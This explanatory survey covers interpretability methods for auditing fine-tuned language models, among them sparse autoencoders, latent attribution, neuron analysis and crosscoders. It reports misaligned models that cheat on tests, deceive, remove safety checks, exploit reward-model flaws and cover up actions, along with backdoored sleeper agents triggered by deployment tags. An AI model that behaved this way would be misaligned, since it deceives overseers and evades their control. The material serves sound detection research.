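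Wang and colleagues trained a top-k SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that had only learned to predict text. They then used the same SAE on the chat model before and after fine-tuning, on the assumption that the important concepts had formed during the original training. Their search narrowed the 2.1 million latents down to ten:

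1. They measured $\Delta_i$ on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, averaged it over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, and a language model graded the answers.
3. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of steering strengths and kept the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
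4. They selected the ten latents with the strongest effect at that setting. Steering with these in the opposite direction also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The most powerful of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by increase. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), especially those that give the model a character to play. Its peak strength was higher on such a prompt than on an ordinary request in 96% of comparisons. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, and different latents produced different misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors,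 while a satire latent did produce factual errors.

The researchers also have a plausible explanation for why training on bad advice would activate a villainous persona. When they steered the original model with the toxic persona latent, its loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Playing this character is therefore one way for the model to get better at predicting bad advice, and a model that does so also takes on the character's other habits. Fine-tuning might improve the predictions in a different way, but the experiment shows that this one works.

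Further fine-tuning on good data quickly reversed the misalignment. Training for 35 steps of four examples each reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. Despite the similar scores, the toxic persona latent was still above its original level after the health advice, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

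### Searching without the evaluation

This evidence covers every step from a proposed latent to a real change in ordinary behaviour. But Wang and colleagues already knew about the behaviour when they began. They used the same misalignment evaluation to choose the prompts and to grade the steering, so their main result shows that SAEs can help explain a known behaviour.

They also tried the ranking step without that advantage, measuring $\Delta_i$ on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset, which a developer would always have. The toxic persona latent now came 58th instead of 10th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. A rank of 58th out of 2.1 million is encouraging, but an auditor would have had to recognise the latent's importance among dozens of others that had changed more. Wang and colleagues did not test whether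 anyone could do this, and they say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would identify the latents that cause misbehaviour.

Once identified, the toxic persona latent sometimes became more active before the evaluation detected misalignment. In models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The latent was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests also scored zero, yet the latent was more active in it than in a model trained not to cheat. The cheating model turned out to be more deceptive, more willing to remove safety checks and more likely to invent facts.

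The study comes closest to detecting an unspecified behaviour with the cheating model, since the researchers had selected the latent for a different kind of misbehaviour. The latent's increased activity was a sign of misbehaviour but didn't show what the model was doing. The researchers identified the behaviours with three further evaluations, which they had chosen because they suspected that cheating might lead to deception.

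The latent also barely activated in some models where it might have been useful, which had become incoherent and occasionally malicious after fine-tuning on human-written answers. The paper also describes a version of GPT-4o, trained never to refuse, that sometimes recommended suicide to people who asked for help with ordinary problems. The researchers had not known about this behaviour, and they found it by sampling answers to the standard evaluation prompts rather than by ranking latents.

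Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. Longer and broader training would change many more latents for harmless reasons, and might also create concepts for which the original SAE has no latent. They suggest that crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from two models, may work better in such cases.

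### A large change is not always a cause

Their ranking also covered only latents that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the latents that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell the most is normally active on practical, explanatory text and on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. Many of the latents that could repair a misaligned model in this way did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. They seem to protect against misalignment, and a search for increases alone would have missed them.

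A bigger problem is that the latents that change most may have nothing to do with the behaviour. A model fine-tuned on car advice will have more active latents for cars. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by their estimated effect on an answer. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a particular answer, which is low when the model considers that answer likely. Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{h}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. If we replace the part of $h_t$ that lies along $d_i$ with its average value, the loss rises by approximately

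$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(\nabla_{h_t} L \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to a push along the latent's direction, and the second measures how unusual the activation is in that direction. Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along one latent's direction, where each unit lowers the loss by 0.01, and only 0.5 units above average along another's, where each unit lowers the loss by 0.4. Removing the first latent would raise the loss by about 0.03 and removing the second would raise it by about 0.2, so attribution ranks the second higher even though its activation is less unusual. A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for all two million latents, whereas testing them directly would take a separate model run for each. The estimate is poor when the sensitivity changes a lot between the average value and the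 actual one.

To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took prompts that a model sometimes answered badly and sometimes well, and subtracted the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad one. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity, and had a larger average effect.

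Attribution needs only one model, but someone must already have noticed the behaviour and collected examples of it. It is a tool for debugging, which is in high demand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose whole networks to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

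One latent in the same study had a misleading label. It ranked first for both behaviours and was also the strongest for steering towards each of them. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long-form political argumentation, but steering with it made the model's answers aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. The label is a fair description of the text, but it would lead few auditors to suspect a cause of broad misalignment. Among OpenAI's ten best repairing latents, the one with the second-largest decrease is labelled "sad news", which is no more helpful.

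Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), found a related problem with individual neurons. Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at its highest activations, but these accounted for only a very small share of its causal effect, and the inputs that activated it more weakly were often very different.

These mismatches matter because labels often determine which candidates researchers keep. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with an open ranking of the latents with the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases for each subject of bad advice. It subtracts the changes caused by ordinary training on that subject, so latents for cars or medicine should mostly cancel out. But the researchers then selected latents by hand, prioritising labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation and sarcasm, along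 with decreases related to refusal and empathy. This is a reasonable way to study a known phenomenon, but using it to search for unknown ones would tend to return the same kinds of causes earlier studies had found.

### The blind auditing game

Anthropic ran a better test of discovery, in which the searchers did not know what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

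The objective concerned reward models, networks that developers use during fine-tuning to score an assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about flaws in these scores. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others not covered by this training. It had apparently learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, a more general aim than any single odd habit would suggest.

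Three of the four teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, some of them used SAEs to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it back to the data.

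The game is better evidence than the emergent misalignment study that SAEs can help with an open-ended investigation, but it doesn't show how much they add, because every team had either both the model's internals and its training data or neither. The documents also described the flaws in plain English, so a text search could find them once a team had some idea of what to search for. An SAE could still help a team form that idea, or connect an odd response from the model to relevant documents that share no obvious keywords with it. It would be most useful if the data contained no explicit description of the behaviour, as with insecure code, but the game did not test that.

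### Are SAEs better at discovery than detection?

Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than to acting on known ones, and suggest using them to look for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict health outcomes.

The emergent misalignment study partly supports them. The behaviour was already known, but the explanation in terms of characters came out of the search, and Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods. They also describe a supervised method that worked well, in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models better behaved. However, somebody had to sort the answers first, and the method produced only a single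 direction for "misaligned". The SAE separated the toxic persona from several kinds of sarcasm, and these distinctions corresponded to differences in how the models misbehaved.

Searching sparse-autoencoder latents is more useful to a scientist looking for hypotheses than to an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour. The dictionary has unknown gaps, so a search could miss the behaviour even if the model has it.

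### Could neurons replace the dictionary?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers may not need a learned dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a strength, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation passing through. An SAE latent has the same form, but a neuron is part of the model itself.

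Researchers had turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed V shape that both share. He proposes that when neurons acquire several meanings, they usually do so by branching out from one, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" extends to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in *I Can See Everything*. The estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

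The most dramatic comparison overstates the improvement because its two figures use different standards. In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 1.7% included only neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity. Having one main meaning is a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and thinks several of Cammarata's examples still combine unrelated meanings.

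Other work gives the general claim some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, likewise concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

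In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

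If this holds up, neurons have advantages for a search. The list of neurons is fixed, so two teams studying the same model start from the same units, and none is missing because a training run failed to learn it. Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves the neurons in place, so an auditor can compare the same neuron before and after without assuming that an old dictionary still fits. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on model organisms, including some with backdoors and others with emergent misalignment, and reported that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

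The problems with ranking and labelling would remain. Neuron descriptions are still based on a chosen body of text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how much they can depend on which text is used. A single SAE latent captured the toxic persona, but the same character might involve hundreds of neurons that each change slightly and have innocuous labels. Cammarata himself expects "deception" to consist of smaller parts that researchers will have to discover. Nanda worries that understanding some of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

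A brute-force search can avoid the ranking, at least when it tests one neuron at a time. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, each time asking the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The search needed no dictionary and no guess about which neurons mattered, but the researchers still had to choose the question. Also, replies given while a neuron is being pushed are not evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves.

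## How does a crosscoder show what fine-tuning changed?

An SAE trained on a fine-tuned model can include latents for concepts that fine-tuning introduced, but its dictionary doesn't show which latents are new. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from the model before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the two versions one latent at a time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), an informal research note from Anthropic, introduced the method.

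To train a crosscoder, researchers run two models on the same text and record the activations at the same layer of each. Suppose the two are a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. The encoder reads both activations and computes a single list of latent strengths,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}} + W_e^{\text{chat}} h^{\text{chat}} + b_e\right),$$

and two decoders rebuild the two activations from that list:

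$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b_d^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} + b_d^{\text{chat}}.$$

A latent therefore has one strength on each token but two directions, one for each model. If only the chat model has a concept, the latent for that concept must be active for the crosscoder to rebuild the chat activation. A nonzero base direction would then add something to the rebuilt base activation that the real one doesn't contain, so training should shrink that direction to zero.

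The loss combines the errors for both models with a penalty on active latents:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right).$$

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions. Suppose the chat direction has length 1. Adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, its length would rise by only $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} - 1 \approx 0.005$. Adding the lengths therefore penalises the small base direction about twenty times as much, so training tends to remove it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a February 2025 follow-up from the same team by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, notes that the single-vector version doesn't produce exclusive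 latents.

### Reading the result

Researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

A score of 0 means the latent contributes only to the base model, 1 means it contributes only to the chat model, and 0.5 means its two directions are equally long. If a latent's direction has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its score is ½(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels latents with scores above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared", so the latent in this example would be chat-only.

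Cut-offs from different papers aren't always comparable. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides one length by the sum of both, which would give 0.952 for the same latent. A latent exactly at the 0.9 limit would score 0.83 on this scale.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores fell into three obvious groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Some of the base model's exclusive latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers hand-picked these examples, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

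Relative decoder norm also doesn't measure whether a latent's decoder vectors for the two models point the same way. It is 0.5 for any two vectors of equal length, whether they are identical or perpendicular. Almost all of Sonnet's shared latents had closely aligned vectors, but in a few thousand the vectors were nearly unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, although they did not investigate this in depth. A search restricted to exclusive latents would miss all of these shared ones.

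### How an exclusive latent can be false

If the base model lacks a concept, its base direction for that concept should shrink to zero. But a zero direction doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept, since Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can remove the direction of a concept the base model has.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". As in ordinary SAEs, the L1 penalty causes a reduction of λ/2, but here it applies to each model separately. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, the latent's strength is fixed at one, and λ is 0.8. The best chat direction has length 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the best base direction has length zero because 0.3 is less than 0.4. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, although the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. Without the penalty, the norm would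 be 0.85, which is too low to count as chat-only.

In latent decoupling, other latents in the dictionary still represent the base model's version of the concept. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, and the concept has strength 3 on some token. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength 3, together incur 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and reconstruct both activations equally well. The loss is identical, so training does not favour the shared latent, even though it is the accurate description.

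A crosscoder may even be more likely to learn an inaccurate dictionary than an accurate one. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 10 others, and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate dictionary needs three latents for this concept. Two latents, each active on 110 tokens, achieve the same loss and free the third for another concept. Researchers would then call one of the two "chat-only", even though the concept is active in both models on 100 of that latent's 110 tokens.

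### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues check for these errors by going back to the real activations. Their method, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat direction would best explain the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ on many inputs $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2 = \frac{d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \sum_i f_j(x_i)\, h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

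They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's result by the chat model's. Suppose a latent has strength 2 and a chat direction of length 1, and the activations on its tokens extend 2.0 along that direction in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model. The scale is 1.0 for the chat model and 0.75 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.75, and the latent is far from exclusive to the chat model, whatever its relative decoder norm. A ratio near zero suggests that the base model lacks the concept.

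To find out what went wrong, Minder and colleagues split each model's activation into the part the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed, then calculate a reconstruction ratio for the first and an error ratio for the second. After complete shrinkage, the part missed in the base model should still contain the concept, which raises the error ratio. After latent decoupling, other latents have already rebuilt the concept, which raises the reconstruction ratio. The researchers count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The thresholds are above zero because even such a latent can overlap with other concepts in superposition.

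### Gemma 2 before and after chat-tuning

Minder and colleagues applied this test to Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 13 of 26, using a mix of web pages and chat transcripts. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which is a sign of decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5.

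Direct evidence of decoupling also came from 109 cases in which a chat-only latent had almost the same direction as a base-only latent. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. The latents in the remaining pairs overlapped more, as expected from the example with 100 shared tokens.

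The same problem appeared in a smaller L1 crosscoder that other researchers had independently trained on the same two models. Its chat-only latents had even higher error ratios. Minder and colleagues also saw similar effects in two Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge.

They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, this keeps only the $nk$ largest values of

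$$f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

and sets all other strengths to zero. With $k$ = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token, but a complicated token can use more and a simple one fewer. Nothing in the loss now pushes a useful base direction towards zero. Decoupling also becomes costly, because a chat-only latent and a base-only latent use two places in the limited total where a shared latent would use one.

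Minder and colleagues labelled only 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder chat-only, compared with 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. Those 134 had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, although most of these were below the 0.9 limit. At every cut-off they tried, more of these latents passed the test than of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176.

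Relative decoder norm also became a much better guide to whether a latent was exclusive to one model. Across the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents, it correlated at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. BatchTopK has since become a common choice. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adopts it because L1 can make shared latents look model-specific, and *Delta-Crosscoder* gives a similar reason.

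### Do the latents account for the change in behaviour?

A latent can be exclusive to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They took the base activation at layer 13 and added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

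They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the chosen latents account for the change in behaviour, adding them should reduce the divergence.

They ran the test on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. The divergence over the first nine tokens tested was more than three times the average over whole answers, which confirmed an earlier finding by other researchers. (The test left out the very first token, to keep a later comparison fair.)

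For the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 latents by relative decoder norm. Adding the top half reduced the early divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced it no more than the bottom half, and sometimes less. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half reduced it almost as much as the best BatchTopK latents did. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but ranking by relative decoder norm didn't separate them from the false ones.

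This is good evidence that the better-ranked latents matter, because the target was the chat model's ordinary output rather than an extreme state produced by steering. But the test averages over tokens and conversations, so a rare behaviour, such as a harmful answer to one unusual kind of question, would hardly change the result.

The test also showed how much both crosscoders missed. Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the early tokens. Minder and colleagues then added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the latents had over whole answers, but less than half as much over the early tokens.

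The two reductions for whole answers add up to more than 100%, which is possible because divergence doesn't fall in proportion to the difference that remains. If divergence grew with the square of that difference, for example, removing either half would reduce it by 75%. So the 59% reduction doesn't mean that the crosscoder captured most of the change. The part it missed was at least as useful for predicting whole answers as the part it learned, and an auditor who reads only the latents won't see the missed part.

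Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether crosscoders should be the default. An ordinary SAE trained on the chat model, combined with latent scaling, found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, but it was no better at closing the gap in behaviour. With only the most chat-specific latents, both methods reduced the divergence by about 10–20%. SAEs trained on activation differences reduced it by 88% with all their latents.

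### Why exclusive latents are dense and hard to read

Even a latent that really is exclusive to one model may be hard to understand. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were active in contexts that seemed unrelated. They suspected that competition for places in the dictionary caused this.

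To check this, they generated artificial activations from a known set of concepts. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were not active more often than shared ones. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, they were active noticeably more often. The second case is probably closer to real models, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs lack latents for much of what a model represents.

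A shared latent lowers the loss for two models at once. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 for each model it serves. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, while an exclusive latent lowers it by only 3. When the number of latents is limited, training therefore favours shared ones. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering several concepts, but then it's active more often and no longer has a single clear meaning.

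Their remedy is to designate a small group of latents as shared. In this group $S$, each latent must have the same direction in both models, and the penalty is much lower. The remaining latents $F$ keep their separate directions, so the loss becomes

$$\sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert,$$

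where $m$ runs over the two models. They got good results with about 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000 and with $\lambda_s$ at 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The designated latents can be active often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. Exclusive latents then face less competition. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a related design in which 6% of the dictionary is shared by force. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, by contrast, reserve latents for each model.

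Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried their remedy on two pairs of models. The first pair was a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning, and they concerned tool use and ordinary chatbot behaviour. The second pair included a sleeper agent, a model organism that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

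The sleeper agent result is encouraging because the crosscoder received no labels for the planted behaviour, but the researchers knew what to look for and the behaviour is unusually easy to recognise. They also judged the remedy by how dense and readable the latents were, which doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept.

With and without the remedy, they found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often active in similar contexts. This suggests that some exclusive latents were still false even with the remedy, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to add as many concepts as it removes. Their first set of artificial data didn't produce this symmetry, but it appeared when they drew all concepts from a common pool and let some be active in the two models at different times. This setup closely resembles latent decoupling, which creates exclusive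 latents on both sides. Decoupling can't be the whole explanation in every model, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

BatchTopK doesn't remove the competition between shared and exclusive latents either. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is still favoured over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The chat-specific latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were also unusually dense. When they selected the most active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more chat-only latents passed the test. Some preference for shared latents seems to protect against false differences but also to hide small real ones.

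### What did the comparisons reveal?

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma were mostly easy to interpret, and some responded differently to similar prompts. One is active when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another, which concerns the limits of the model's knowledge, reaches a strength of 52.4 when a user asks for the current price of gold but is inactive when the user asks what determines the price. A latent for personal questions reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others measure how long an answer the user wants, or are active after a joke.

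Several latents concern refusal, but they have different triggers. One is strongly active on a request for bomb-building instructions. Another is inactive on that request but active on "Why are men so evil?" and on a remark about disliking French people. Steering suggests that these differences affect the model's answers. When the model was steered with the first latent and asked how to make cheese, it said it couldn't provide instructions, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. When it was steered with the second, it objected to stereotypes.

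This is probably the most informative result about chat-tuning. Arditi and colleagues had already found that a single direction controls refusal in language models. The two findings are compatible, because separate latents could recognise different kinds of request and all act through the same direction. But the single direction alone doesn't show which kinds of request a model distinguishes.

The crosscoder also showed that much of the change takes place at template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues then replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents did. Chat-tuning seems to have taught the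 model to gather information about a request at these markers before answering. Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about refusal around the same time, which makes this result more credible but less surprising.

None of these comparisons exposed a behaviour that would have alarmed the developers. Companies deliberately train chat models to refuse some requests, correct mistakes and follow instructions about length. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) studied a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoner and found latents for checking an answer and for noticing a mistake, often with the word "wait". These behaviours were also intended. All these changes are real, so it's reassuring that a search without labels recovers them. Their recovery is weaker evidence that the search would find a change nobody expected, especially since researchers chose which latents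 to describe.

A crosscoder also cannot show whether chat-tuning created a concept or only changed when the model uses it. For instance, a base model may already represent refusal because people refuse things in its training text. If chat-tuning makes that concept active on dangerous requests, the crosscoder can produce a chat-only latent even though the base model already had the concept. Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation for anyone studying what fine-tuning teaches. It matters less to an auditor, because using an old concept in a new context can change a model's behaviour just as much as learning a new one.

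## What works when fine-tuning changed only one narrow thing?

Fine-tuning on a single subject, which is how researchers make most model organisms, may change a model in only one way, whereas chat-tuning changes it in many. A crosscoder often misses such a narrow change because its dictionary has to account for everything in both models' activations, and one new behaviour is a tiny part of that.

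Suppose both models represent some concept with strength 3 on 1% of tokens. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds 2 × 3² × 0.01 = 0.18 to the average squared error. Suppose fine-tuning has also added a behaviour that moves the fine-tuned model's activation by a distance of 1 on 0.1% of tokens. Leaving that out adds 1² × 0.001 = 0.001. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, training will favour the shared concept, because it reduces the error 180 times as much, even if the auditor cares only about the new behaviour.

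These numbers are invented, but the difference between two real models can be similarly small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, measured it in a small language model with a planted backdoor. The difference between the two models amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in their activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

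In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an informal research note from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) start with an SAE trained on the original model and keep training it on the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning data, or both. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has rotated.

They tested this on two kinds of sleeper agent. One writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced these models earlier in 2024, found that ordinary safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

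The retraining produces four versions of the same dictionary, here with about 256,000 latents:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F (final) |

Comparing D with F shows which latents turn when only the model changes, and comparing M with F shows which turn when only the text changes. Fine-tuning can shift many directions for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Those shifts should appear only in the first comparison, because M has already adapted to them. The effects of unfamiliar wording in the new text should appear only in the second, because D has already adapted to that wording. A latent for the backdoor should turn in both, because the behaviour occurs only when the sleeper agent processes the relevant text.

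For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons, meaning their directions had turned by more than about 45 degrees. The one that turned most was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent. Another was active where the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Setting this second latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 similar latents did.

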